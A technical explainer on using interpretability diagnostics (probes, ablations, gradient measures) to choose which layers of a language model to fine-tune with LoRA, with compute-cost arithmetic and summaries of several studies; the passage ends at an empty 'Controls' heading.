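# Using interpretability diagnostics to choose which layers of a neural network to train

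## What is being chosen and what it can save

Engineers usually adapt a trained neural network to a new task by training it a little further on new examples. They can update only some of its layers, which may take less time and memory and leaves a smaller set of changes to store. Layer selection is the choice of which layers to update. Language models have dozens of layers, and engineers commonly train a small correction in every one instead of choosing among them.

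Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, offers measurements that might inform the choice. Some measure how easily a simple classifier can read a label from a layer's internal activity. Others measure how much the model's answer changes when a layer's contribution is removed, or how sensitive the training error is to changes in a layer's weights. A diagnostic is a measurement made before the main training run to pick the layers. The alternatives are rules that need no measurement, which are to train every layer, the last few, or a handful picked at random. A diagnostic is worth using only if it beats those rules, and the potential benefit depends on what a good choice saves.

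### Layers, freezing and LoRA

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers that share one design but have different weights. Each layer has two working parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. The MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small network of its own) processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this:

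h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

So the vector h is a running representation, and whatever layer 3 adds to it is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, an output head converts h into probabilities for the next token. Layer 1 is at the bottom, next to the input, and the last layer is at the top.

Fine-tuning is the further training of such a model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Freezing a layer means leaving its weights unchanged during that training, although the layer goes on doing its computation. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes all the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

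W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 numbers in all, or 0.4% of the original. The pair B and A is an adapter. Raising the rank makes the adapter larger and lets it express more complicated corrections.

Work on LoRA uses the word "layer" in different ways. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a whole transformer block, attention and MLP together, as does most work on layer selection. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the well-known advice to apply LoRA to "all layers", but the experiments behind that advice compare kinds of weight matrix rather than blocks. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse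 than adapters on the MLP matrices alone, even with about the same number of parameters. These results are good evidence against skipping the MLPs, but they provide little evidence about whether adapting only 8 of 36 blocks would be enough.

### Probes, and three questions they run together

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from the activations of one layer (the numbers the layer outputs for a given input). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) presented probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. If h is the activation vector at some layer, the probe computes softmax(Vh + b), where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only V and b, leaving the network unchanged. The probe's accuracy on examples held back from its training shows only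 whether the layer contains information about the label in a form that a linear classifier can use.

A later layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it, but probes often do better on later layers because the information is in a form they can use more easily. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block, with a drop at almost every step.

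If the information a task needs sits in certain layers, perhaps only those layers need updating. *LAET* (2025) applies this idea by using probing accuracy to pick the layers to fine-tune. Two margin parameters control how many layers are selected. In one test, looser and tighter margins selected 15 and 18 layers, with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.88.

The trouble is that the idea treats three questions as one:

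- Where can a probe read the information?
- Which layers does the model use when it produces its answer?
- Where would an update help most?

A probe addresses only the first question. Answering the second requires changing the model's computation, for instance by ablation, which means zeroing a part's output and checking how the model's answer changes. The third question is about a model that does not exist yet, so the direct way to answer it is to train that model.

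The running representation is one reason the answers can differ. Information that layer 5 writes to it may remain readable through thirty later layers that do nothing with it. Alain and Bengio found that information can be readable even in a network that has not learned to use it. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on the layers cut the error from 8% to 2% before any training, when all the weights were random.

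Zeroing a layer can also ruin the answer even when training it would gain nothing, because the layer already does its job well. Where training could help, a good update may still be hard to find. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates the amount of error a layer could in principle correct from how easily training can reach that correction. In the paper's measurements of GPT-2 models, the early layers had the most error to correct and were also the hardest to optimise.

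It is unclear whether high probe accuracy at a layer is a reason to train that layer or to leave it alone. Training might help because the relevant information is there, or it might be unnecessary because the layer already does what the task needs.

### What a training step costs

Training on an example takes two passes through the network. The forward pass computes the model's output. The backward pass starts from the error in that output and moves down through the layers, computing gradients, which give the direction to change each weight.

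Thinking Machines count the operations for a single weight matrix W with N rows and N columns. The forward pass multiplies W by the input, which takes N² multiply-add operations. In full fine-tuning, the backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the matrix's input, which the layers below need, and the gradient with respect to W itself. Each takes another N² operations, for a total of 3N². LoRA still computes the input gradient but not the gradient for W, because W is frozen. Instead, it does small calculations on the thin matrices, which brings the total to 2N² + 6NR, where R is the rank. With N at 4,096 and R at 16, the extra term is about 2% of N², small enough to ignore in a rough count. The count leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another inside attention, which can become significant on long texts.

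With LoRA, the backward pass through a layer takes about as much compute as the forward pass. The backward pass has to go through every layer from the top down to the lowest one with an adapter, including any frozen layers between them, because the gradient can reach the adapter only through those layers. It can stop there. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) proves that, for a plain layered network with the first k of L layers frozen, the backward calculation needs 2(L − k) steps instead of 2L.

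For a model with L layers whose lowest trained layer is number m, one example therefore costs about

L + (L − m + 1) units.

The number of trained layers does not appear in the formula. Only the position of the lowest one does. In a 36-layer model the consequences look like this:

| Layers with LoRA | Forward | Backward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Top 8 | 36 | 8 | 44 |
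| 8 spread from the first to the last | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| 8 within the upper half, lowest is layer 19 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Top 8, with stored outputs from below | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Training eight adapters spread over the full depth of the network takes as much computation as training thirty-six. If a diagnostic includes layer 1 in its selection, training fewer layers therefore saves no computation.

Full-weight training differs a little because each trained layer adds its own weight gradient. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) counts three units per layer when every layer trains, plus a term for the output head. Without the head, training all 36 layers takes 108 units and training the top 8 takes 52. By the same logic, training eight layers spread from first to last takes about 80, so a scattered choice does save something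 here.

The last row of the table relies on caching. Frozen layers at the bottom give the same output whenever they process the same text, so they don't need to run again. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) describes how to store the output of the last frozen layer on disk, drop the frozen layers, and use the stored outputs as a new dataset. These outputs can take up a lot of space. Chen and colleagues needed 336.8 GiB for a 6.7-billion-parameter model and one dataset of coding exercises. The method also needs fixed inputs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its training texts during training, so a cache made in advance does not contain them.

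A step takes 16 units only if it reads from a finished cache, and filling the cache takes a complete forward pass over the data. Caching therefore saves nothing in a run of one epoch (one pass through the dataset). Over three epochs, the top-8 case takes 44 + 16 + 16 = 76 units, while training everything takes 3 × 72 = 216. That makes the top-8 case about 2.8 times as fast over the whole run, compared with 4.5 times once the cache is full.

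### How well the arithmetic holds up

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) timed almost exactly these cases in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*. They put adapters in about a third of the layers of four models and compared the speed with that of LoRA in every layer, using a single H200 graphics processor.

| Arrangement | Speed-up from the unit count | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest layer trained | 1.00 | 1.08–1.13 |
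| Lower half frozen, no cache | 1.33 | 1.41–1.45 |
| Lower half frozen, reading from cache | 2.00 | 1.90–1.93 |
| Same, three epochs including filling the cache | 1.71 | 1.72–1.73 |

The two cached rows cover the three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The half-billion-parameter model gained less, reaching 1.46 with a full cache. The output head is a plausible cause, since caching does not remove it and it makes up a larger share of a small model.

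The agreement is good for such a crude count. The count mostly errs by underestimating the speed-up from using fewer adapters, which is around 10% with no cache even when depth gives none. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025) offers a reason: an adapter adds several small operations that the processor has to carry out one after another, and these take more time than their arithmetic would suggest. In Ko's measurements on GPT-2 XL with texts of 512 tokens, a forward and backward pass took about 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 with full fine-tuning, although LoRA does a third less arithmetic. Time estimates based on operation counts alone are likely to have similar errors, especially with small models and small batches.

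Other measurements are consistent with this. Ogawa and colleagues adapted half the layers of RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. Training ran about 1.1 times as fast when the selected half included the first layers and almost 1.4 times as fast when it did not. On LLaMA 2-7B, training ran 1.25 times as fast with early layers included, a larger gain than depth can explain. *Aletheia* (2026), which picks half the layers by the size of their gradients, reports time savings of 15–28%. Without caching, it is therefore realistic to expect training to run about 10–40% faster when half as many layers are adapted. Selections that include an early layer tend towards the lower end of that range, though the gain on LLaMA 2-7B was higher.

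The top layers are often not the best ones to train. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on coding exercises, training only the first k blocks, the last k, or k random ones, for several values of k. Training the last k generally led to the highest final training loss, and training random sets led to the lowest. Among the random sets, those with blocks spread more evenly over the depth tended to do better. But an even spread saves much less computation than the same number of layers at the top, and with LoRA it saves hardly any.

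Ko found the same conflict on LLaMA 2-7B with a method that trains selected columns of the weight matrices and uses no adapters. Training all 32 layers took six hours and four minutes and raised the average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 45.9 to 52.0. Training only the upper 24 layers reached the same score in five and a quarter hours. Training only the upper 16 cut the time by 29%, to four hours and nineteen minutes, but lost most of the gain, with a score of 47.1. These results come from one model and one test, so they don't establish a general threshold.

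### Savings that are not training time

Papers on layer selection often report the reduction in trainable parameters. This is the easiest saving to obtain and usually the least valuable. At a fixed rank, it depends only on how many layers have adapters. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at rank 16, Zuo and colleagues count about 2.98 million adapter parameters over all 28 layers and 0.85 million over 8. Both numbers are tiny beside the 1.5 billion frozen parameters, and cutting the adapter parameters by a factor of 3.5 does not make anything else 3.5 times smaller or faster.

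Memory is a more serious constraint, since it decides whether a training run fits on a given machine. The weights take up memory even when they are frozen. Training also needs memory for each trained weight's gradients and optimizer records, and for the activations that the forward pass must keep until the backward pass has used them. In full-weight training, the gradients and optimizer records take up a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues found that each extra trainable copy of one block in their 6.7-billion-parameter model needed 1.51 GiB with 16-bit weights and 3.02 GiB with 32-bit weights. Three quarters of that is gradients and optimizer records, which a frozen block would not need.

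LoRA has already removed most of this burden, so the remaining memory savings come mainly from activations. The backward pass stops at the lowest adapter, so the layers below it take less computing time and don't need to store activations. On GPT-2 Medium, Xu and colleagues measured about 56% less peak memory and 30–34% less training time when adapters of identical size were near the output rather than the input. Half-depth selections save less. Ogawa and colleagues report savings of close to 20% on RoBERTa and around 15% on LLaMA 2-7B, where the selection included early layers.

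The finished adapter for one task takes little storage, but the total can add up for a company that keeps a separate adapter for each customer. Zuo and colleagues calculate that a hundred rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B take about 1.19 GB if they cover every layer and 0.34 GB if they cover eight. The position of the layers doesn't affect these sizes, and halving the rank would also halve them.

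Adapters can also slow serving, so that users wait longer for a response. A model used for a single task can avoid this delay, because an engineer can add the product BA into W after training, leaving the model the same size and speed as before. But merging ties the whole model to that task. A server that handles many tasks at once, as Thinking Machines describe, keeps one copy of the original weights and many separate adapters, whose extra operations run on every request. Xu and colleagues cite reports of slowdowns of up to 54% from unmerged LoRA, and they treat adapting fewer layers as one of the main ways to reduce the delay. If so, eight adapters spread over the full depth would help such a server as much as eight at the top, although the only saving in training would be the small overhead of each adapter left out.

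Anyone choosing layers should therefore first decide which resource they most need to save. The number of trained layers matters for storage and serving, but training time and memory depend far more on how low the lowest trained layer is.

### What the diagnostics cost

The same units can measure the compute needed for each kind of measurement. A probe sweep, which trains one probe for every layer, needs little compute because a single forward pass produces the activations of all layers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a typical method. It runs each text through the model, saves every layer's activations averaged over the tokens, and trains one small linear classifier per layer for 50 passes over the saved data. For a 36-layer model, the forward pass takes 36 units per text. A thousand texts at a vector length of 4,096 produce about 295 MB of activations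 to store. Each classifier has about four thousand weights, so training them adds very little compute. Labeling the texts may take more work than running the sweep.

Measures of how similar a layer's output is to its input, such as the one Ogawa and colleagues use, also need only forward passes and no labels. A gradient measure needs one forward and one full backward pass, or 72 units per example. Xu and colleagues collected their gradient measure for GPT-2 in 1.35 seconds, while the LoRA training took roughly 20,000 seconds.

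Ablation takes more compute per example, because each removed part requires a new run. Zuo and colleagues zero the attention output and the MLP output of every layer separately and measure how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changes. A 36-layer model needs 72 altered passes and one normal pass, or 2,628 units per input. The total stays manageable because they use only 30 inputs by default, which took them 20 to 62 seconds on one A100 processor. Restarting each altered pass at the affected layer, instead of recomputing the layers below it, would cut the work by about half.

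The most direct approach is to train each layer alone for a while and see which one helps most. Each example then needs 36 forward passes, plus backward passes of every length from 1 to 36 layers. That adds up to 1,962 passes through a single layer, 27 times as many as in ordinary LoRA training. A trial on the top layer takes much less compute than the average, while a trial on layer 1 needs a backward pass through all 36 layers. Chen and colleagues, who train full weights and share one frozen forward pass among all their trials, needed about 3 minutes for each extra trial on the last block of their 6.7-billion-parameter model, and roughly 30 times as long for a trial at full depth.

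A main run with LoRA in all 36 layers on 10,000 examples for three epochs takes 2.16 million units of compute. The sample sizes in the comparison below are illustrative, and the compute counts assume texts of equal length.

| Diagnostic | Units per example | Examples | Share of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient measure | 72 | 100 | 0.3% |
| Probe sweep | 36 | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| Ablation sweep | 2,628 | 30 | 3.7% |
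| One trial run per layer | 1,962 | 1,000 | 91% |

The compute needed for probes, gradients or ablations is therefore no real objection to using them. Training only the top 8 layers would save 39% of the main run's compute, ten times what the ablation sweep uses. Of the methods in the table, only the trial runs measure the benefit of an update directly, but even with a tenth of the data and a single epoch, they use nearly as much compute as the main run. They also test layers one at a time, but the choice is of a set of layers, and a 36-layer model has just over 30 million different sets of eight.

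## Simple rules for choosing layers

Probes and ablations need little compute, so the main question is whether they pick better layers than a simple rule would. Six rules can be applied without examining the model's internals: train every layer, the last few, the middle ones, the first few, an evenly spaced set such as every second layer, or a random set.

The rules differ in how much compute they require. In a 36-layer model, LoRA takes 72 units of compute per example when applied to all the layers, 58 when applied to the middle eight, and 44 when applied to the top eight. Training only the first eight saves no compute. Training a random eight saves little, taking roughly 69 units on average, because the lowest layer chosen is on average about layer 4.

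### Training every layer

Training every layer is the default, and Thinking Machines provide some of the best evidence for it. They searched over learning rates, which set the size of each update, separately for every condition. On small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA in all layers learned as well as full fine-tuning. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapters could store. In some runs, large batches (many examples per update) also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help.

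They also suggest why adapters might need to cover the whole network. In a short training run, how much learning from one token changes the prediction of another depends on the dot product of the two tokens' gradients. The parts of the network with the most parameters usually contribute most to that product, so LoRA should train like full fine-tuning only if its adapters sit beside most of the parameters. Transformer blocks are all about the same size, so adapting 8 of 36 would cover less than a quarter of the parameters. Applying the argument to layer choice goes beyond their experiments, which did not vary depth. It also assumes that matching full fine-tuning is the right goal.

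Storage capacity is a weaker reason to adapt every layer, at least in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines estimate that a run on 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplies about 320,000 bits of information. Rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Adapting only a quarter of the layers would leave about 750,000 parameters, more than twice the number of bits.

The main drawback of training every layer, apart from the compute it takes, is that the model may lose other skills. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, the model learned substantially less with LoRA but kept more of its ability on other tasks. Other skills can still decline sharply when LoRA is used in every layer. In *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026), Pang, Sun and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on maths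 problems this way, and its average score on commonsense questions fell from 64.4% to 37.0%. The loss is not inevitable, since training another model, Llama-3-8B, on code raised its commonsense score from 32.0% to 61.7%.

### Surgical fine-tuning

Before LoRA became common, the standard advice was to fine-tune the last few layers and preserve the general features in the earlier ones. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen et al., 2022) showed that the best layers to train depend on how the new data differs from the old. Surgical fine-tuning means training a small group of adjacent layers and freezing the rest.

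Most of their experiments used ResNet image classifiers, which they divided into three or four blocks of layers and a final layer. They trained each classifier on a large dataset, then fine-tuned one part at a time on a small labelled dataset that differed from the first in a known way. They tried three learning rates and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The differences were of three kinds:

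- In an input-level shift, the images are corrupted, for instance by noise or blur, but show the same things. Training the first block worked best.
- In a feature-level shift, the classes stay the same but contain different subtypes, such as different vegetables. A middle block worked best.
- In an output-level shift, the link between features and labels changes. Training only the last layer worked best.

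The table gives accuracy in percent. Lee and colleagues found the best block by training each one separately and comparing the results on held-out data. The last two columns show their attempts to automate the choice.

| Shift | Dataset | All layers | Best block | Relative gradient norm | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | CIFAR-C | 79.9 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 80.9 |
| Input | ImageNet-C | 50.7 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 49.9 |
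| Feature | Living-17 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Feature | Entity-30 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 77.3 |
| Output | CIFAR-Flip | 85.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 17.3 |
| Output | Waterbirds | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| Output | CelebA | 82.2 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 78.5 |

A two-layer network shows why the location of the change matters. Its output is v·φ(Bx), where B is the first layer, v is the last, and φ sets negative numbers to zero. If the new inputs are Ax instead of x, for some invertible matrix A, replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly, since BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing v may not be enough, because the old B may discard information in the new inputs that the correct output depends on. If instead the inputs stay the same but the correct outputs are multiplied by t, multiplying v by t solves the problem, while changing B may not.

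Lee and colleagues also prove that, in a two-layer network, training only the first layer can work better than training both layers when examples are scarce. Full fine-tuning changes the second layer's weights, v, to fit the few new examples, which makes the network less accurate on inputs those examples don't cover.

One experiment tested the idea directly by adding noise to one block of a trained network. Retraining the damaged block worked well, though it was not always the only good choice. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for training the whole network and 33.7% for training only the last layer. When the noise was in the last layer, training the block before it (92.0%) worked as well as training the last layer itself (91.8%).

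Two real-world datasets, on which Lee and colleagues used a vision transformer, fit the pattern less neatly. On tissue images from different hospitals, training only the input embedding reached 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for training all layers. On satellite images from different regions, training only the last three layers reached 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers.

### The two automatic criteria

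Trying every block takes as many training runs as there are blocks, so Lee and colleagues tested two cheaper criteria based on gradients. The relative gradient norm of a weight tensor (one array of weights) is

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

where θ is the tensor's weights and g is the gradient of the error with respect to them. A high value means that the new data call for a large change relative to the size of the weights. At every epoch, the method rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each tensor's learning rate by the result. It therefore adjusts the emphasis throughout training and never picks a fixed set of layers in advance.

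The signal-to-noise criterion divides the squared mean of the gradient values by their variance. It is meant to find layers whose gradients are mostly noise, since training those layers might distort what the network has already learned. The method freezes every tensor that scores below a threshold, which an engineer has to tune.

The relative gradient norm method matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets. Among six methods that need only one run, its average rank was 1.29 (1 is best), compared with 2.71 for full fine-tuning and 4.14 for the signal-to-noise method. The signal-to-noise method did worse than full fine-tuning on five datasets and failed badly on CIFAR-Flip, where each label y from 0 to 9 is replaced by 9 − y.

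The gains were less impressive. Choosing layers by relative gradient norm improved on full fine-tuning by about 0.8 points on average, less than a third of the 2.8 points gained by training the best single block, found by trying each one.

These results may not apply directly to language models. The advantage of training one block shrank as the new dataset grew, and Lee and colleagues expect training more of the network to work better when data are plentiful. The gaps were also smaller with AdamW, the optimizer that Pang and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues use for LoRA. Someone adapting a language model to legal questions, for example, can't easily tell whether the shift is in the inputs, the features, the outputs or all three.

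An early attempt to transfer the idea had mixed results. In 2023 Lodha and colleagues proposed choosing layers in language encoders by their Fisher score, which is based on squared gradients. Ogawa and colleagues tested the method by using it to choose half the layers of two small encoders for LoRA. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the method averaged 80.8 with DeBERTa, compared with 88.5 for LoRA in every layer. The gap was smaller with RoBERTa, which averaged 84.2 with the method and 87.2 with LoRA in every layer.

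### First, last or middle layers in a language model

Ogawa and colleagues also compared fixed rules with their own diagnostic, which picks the layers whose output differs most from their input. They used each rule to choose six of RoBERTa's 12 layers to train. On the GLUE average, training the first six layers scored 2.5 points lower than using the diagnostic, training the last six scored 1.3 points lower, and training the middle six scored only 0.2 points lower.

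On larger models too, training the middle layers worked about as well as choosing layers with the diagnostic. Ogawa and colleagues compared the two approaches on LLaMA 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, with two maths tests and two coding tests, using both LoRA and PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from different initial values. The diagnostic did better in 13 of the 24 comparisons and the middle layers in 11. The strongest evidence for the diagnostic is one large win, 48.2% against 40.6% for Mistral-7B with LoRA on the coding test HumanEval, but otherwise neither approach was clearly better.

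Zuo and colleagues found a different ordering. They fine-tuned a 36-layer model on 3,000 Chinese instructions and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They had no middle-layer condition.

| Layers trained | First | Last | Random | Chosen by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 24.62 | 21.05 |
| 8 | 17.32 | 19.79 | 19.48 | 17.11 |
| 12 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 16.42 | 12.32 |
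| 20 | 9.77 | 10.33 | 9.84 | 9.04 |
| 28 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 7.30 | 6.97 |
| 32 | 6.03 | 7.08 | 6.30 | 6.32 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

The first layers, which did worst on RoBERTa, beat the last layers and the random sets at every size tested. They nearly tied with the layers chosen by the ablation diagnostic at 4 and 8 layers and beat them at 28 and 32. A comparison with random sets alone would not have shown this. At 12 layers, the diagnostic's improvement is 25% over random sets but 12% over the first 12 layers.

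Training all 36 layers gave the best perplexity by far. Part of that lead may come from the short training run. At the batch size of 64 that Zuo and colleagues give, 3,000 examples for three epochs amount to about 140 updates, and a model with more adapters can change more in that many updates.

The largest reported advantage for training the middle layers comes from Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo2, in sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and of Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning had changed the final layers a great deal and the middle layers much less. They inferred that the middle layers store new knowledge without overwriting the old, and that adapters might work best there.

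To test this, Zhao and colleagues divided the OLMo2 models into five equal segments and concentrated the LoRA parameters in some of them, keeping the total roughly constant. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 7B model scored 37.5% with adapters in one segment and 28% with standard LoRA in every layer. They call the best-scoring segment "upper-middle", but in their notation it is the second fifth from the input.

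The gains on larger models were smaller, and the best segments differed. The 13B model rose from 27% to 30% with the middle three segments, and the 32B model rose from 29% to 32% with the second and third. The ends of the network did worse. The bottom fifth scored 22% on the 13B model and 25% on the 32B, and the top fifth scored 13.5% on the 1B model, compared with 19% for standard LoRA. On ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, the 13B model's accuracy peaked at 47.7% for the fifth of ten segments and fell to 38.2% for the last.

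This is decent evidence against training only one end of these models. It is much weaker evidence that the middle beats training everything.

### Whether the baselines were well tuned

Zhao and colleagues report the ranks they used but describe no search over learning rates for standard LoRA. Oddly, the best result for the 32B model is more than five points below the best for the 7B, although larger models in one family usually do better at school maths. Something in the training or the scoring may have lowered the larger models' scores. The best arrangement also varied from model to model, and picking the best of several results makes its advantage look larger than it is.

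A badly chosen learning rate could account for a gap of this size. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) swept eight learning rates on GSM8K and a coding test. At the lowest rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K and plain LoRA scored 52.8%, a difference of 11 points. But across the whole sweep, plain LoRA reached a higher peak than most of the variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tested ten LoRA methods with careful tuning and similarly found that plain LoRA often matched or beat the supposed improvements. These studies varied the form of the adapter and not its location, so they show that an untuned comparison could produce the mid-block result, but not that the result is wrong.

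The same doubt applies to other claims that training fewer layers beats training all of them. Zuo and colleagues report that training 8 of 28 layers outperformed full-depth LoRA on commonsense questions by 1.3 to 2.2 points, but they used one learning rate throughout. Raising the rank of full-depth LoRA from 4 to 32 lifted its average from 48.5% to 60.4%. Such a large gain from rank, with only 10,000 training examples, suggests that the full-depth baseline could have scored higher.

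Ogawa and colleagues took full-depth LoRA scores from earlier papers and ran the half-depth versions themselves. Training the middle half beat full-depth LoRA in 8 of 12 comparisons, but differences in training code could explain some of the advantage.

Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times for very short runs. That is a sensible starting point, but a fair test would still search separately for each set of layers, because the best rate for 36 adapters may not be the best for eight.

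### Spread-out and random sets

Choosing every second layer avoids relying on one region of the network. On RoBERTa, this scored 0.4 points below the diagnostic of Ogawa and colleagues, doing better than the first or last layers and slightly worse than the middle ones. A set that combined the two ends scored 1.5 points below the diagnostic, so having layers far apart is not enough. Chen and colleagues found that the more evenly spaced random sets tended to reach lower loss, and Xu and colleagues also argue for spreading adapters out. However, few studies have directly tested a fixed even spread on large language models.

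Random sets have a special use. A diagnostic that trains a third of the layers may do well simply because it trains fewer layers, which can reduce forgetting. A random set of the same size separates that effect from the choice itself. Pang and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, using a similarity diagnostic:

| Layers trained | Maths (%) | Commonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 33.4 |
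| All | 51.8 | 25.8 |
| Random set | 51.4 | 27.1 |
| Set chosen by similarity | 52.2 | 31.8 |

The three trained models score within a point of each other on maths, so an engineer who cares only about the target task would gain very little from the diagnostic here. On commonsense, training the random set of layers recovered 1.3 points of what full-depth training lost, while training the layers chosen by the diagnostic recovered 6.0, so most of the diagnostic's benefit came from which layers it picked. Pang and colleagues report that the diagnostic also beat random selection on their other three models.

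In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Henry (2026) measured activity in Qwen 2.5 3B on a scheduling task and used the results to place adapters in layers 28 to 35 (the last eight, counting from zero). There was no important difference between this placement and a random set of layers. The experiment covered one model and one task, with small test sets, so it could easily have missed a gap of a few points. If the two placements do perform equally well, the last eight layers are still the better choice because they take about a third less compute to train.

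Most of these studies give every method the same number of epochs, even though training only the last layers takes less compute. In the time it takes to train all 36 layers, an engineer could train the top eight for about 1.6 times as many steps. The last-layers rule's poor results at equal epochs may therefore understate what it can do on a fixed compute budget.

| Rule | Evidence | When it is the one to beat |
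|---|---|---|
| Every layer | Matches full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' tuned runs; best perplexity in Zuo and colleagues' test | Data are plentiful, and neither compute nor forgetting is a serious concern |
| Last few | Best for output-level shifts in Lee and colleagues' tests; usually poor in language models at equal epochs | Training time or memory is the limit, or only the labels have changed |
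| Middle | About level with the similarity diagnostic of Ogawa and colleagues; ahead of both ends in Zhao and colleagues' tests | The model is a language model and the budget allows up to half the layers |
| First few | Best for corrupted images; ahead of last and random sets in Zuo and colleagues' test; worst on RoBERTa | The form of the input has changed, or an ablation diagnostic favours early layers |
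| Even spread | 0.4 points behind the diagnostic on RoBERTa; lower loss among Chen and colleagues' random sets | The aim is smaller adapters or faster serving, and training time matters less |
| Random | Within 0.4 points of full-depth LoRA on maths in Pang and colleagues' test; no clear loss in Henry's | Someone claims that a diagnostic's particular choice of layers matters |

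## Training a probe at every layer

A probe sweep needs little compute and gives every layer a score, so it is a natural diagnostic to try first. But a careless sweep can produce high accuracy for reasons unrelated to the model, and even after a careful one, researchers may disagree about which layers to train.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose what the probe should predict. In a classification task, it can predict the existing labels, but a free-text task needs a substitute for them. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question on 42 of them, and the probe had to predict which ones.

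A layer produces one vector per token, but the probe needs one vector per example, so the next choice is which token's vector to use or how to combine them. Jalal-Kamali used the last token of the prompt, where the model has read the whole request but has not yet written anything. *LAET* also uses the last token, which gave higher probe accuracy in its tests than the sum or average over all tokens.

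The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next move as it reasoned through grid mazes. Accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, but at every layer the probes were 12 to 16 points more accurate on tokens where the model seemed about to produce direction words than on random tokens.

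The frozen model then processes each example once, and the software saves the chosen token's vector after every layer. This vector should be the running representation after both the attention and MLP parts have added their outputs. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, warns that software does not always return this. For GPT-NeoX models, a standard library option returns the last layer's vector after a final rescaling step, so the last point of the profile isn't comparable with the others. In very deep models, saving fewer layers may be enough. Jalal-Kamali saved vectors from every fourth layer of an 80-layer model.

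The next step is to split the data into training and test sets. Examples that share a source should go in the same set, because otherwise the probe can succeed by recognising the source. Dimofte and colleagues keep all the tokens from one chain of reasoning in the same set. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for facts about how words are spelled, such as the last letter, and never put the same word in both sets.

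The classifier itself is usually a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. For each layer, training looks for the V and b that minimise

average of −log p(correct label | h) + λ‖V‖²

where p = softmax(Vh + b) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the vectors are long and labelled examples are often few. Jalal-Kamali had 8,192 numbers per example and only 100 examples, so a linear classifier could fit the training data perfectly even if the labels were random. The study used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part a probe trained on the other four. A second round of cross-validation inside each training set picked λ, so the test items had no influence on it.

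The last step is to plot held-out accuracy against layer number, with error bars. For accuracy p on n test items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If one label is much more common than the others, balanced accuracy is a better measure. It is the mean of the accuracies for each class, so a probe that always guesses the common label scores no better than chance.

### Controls

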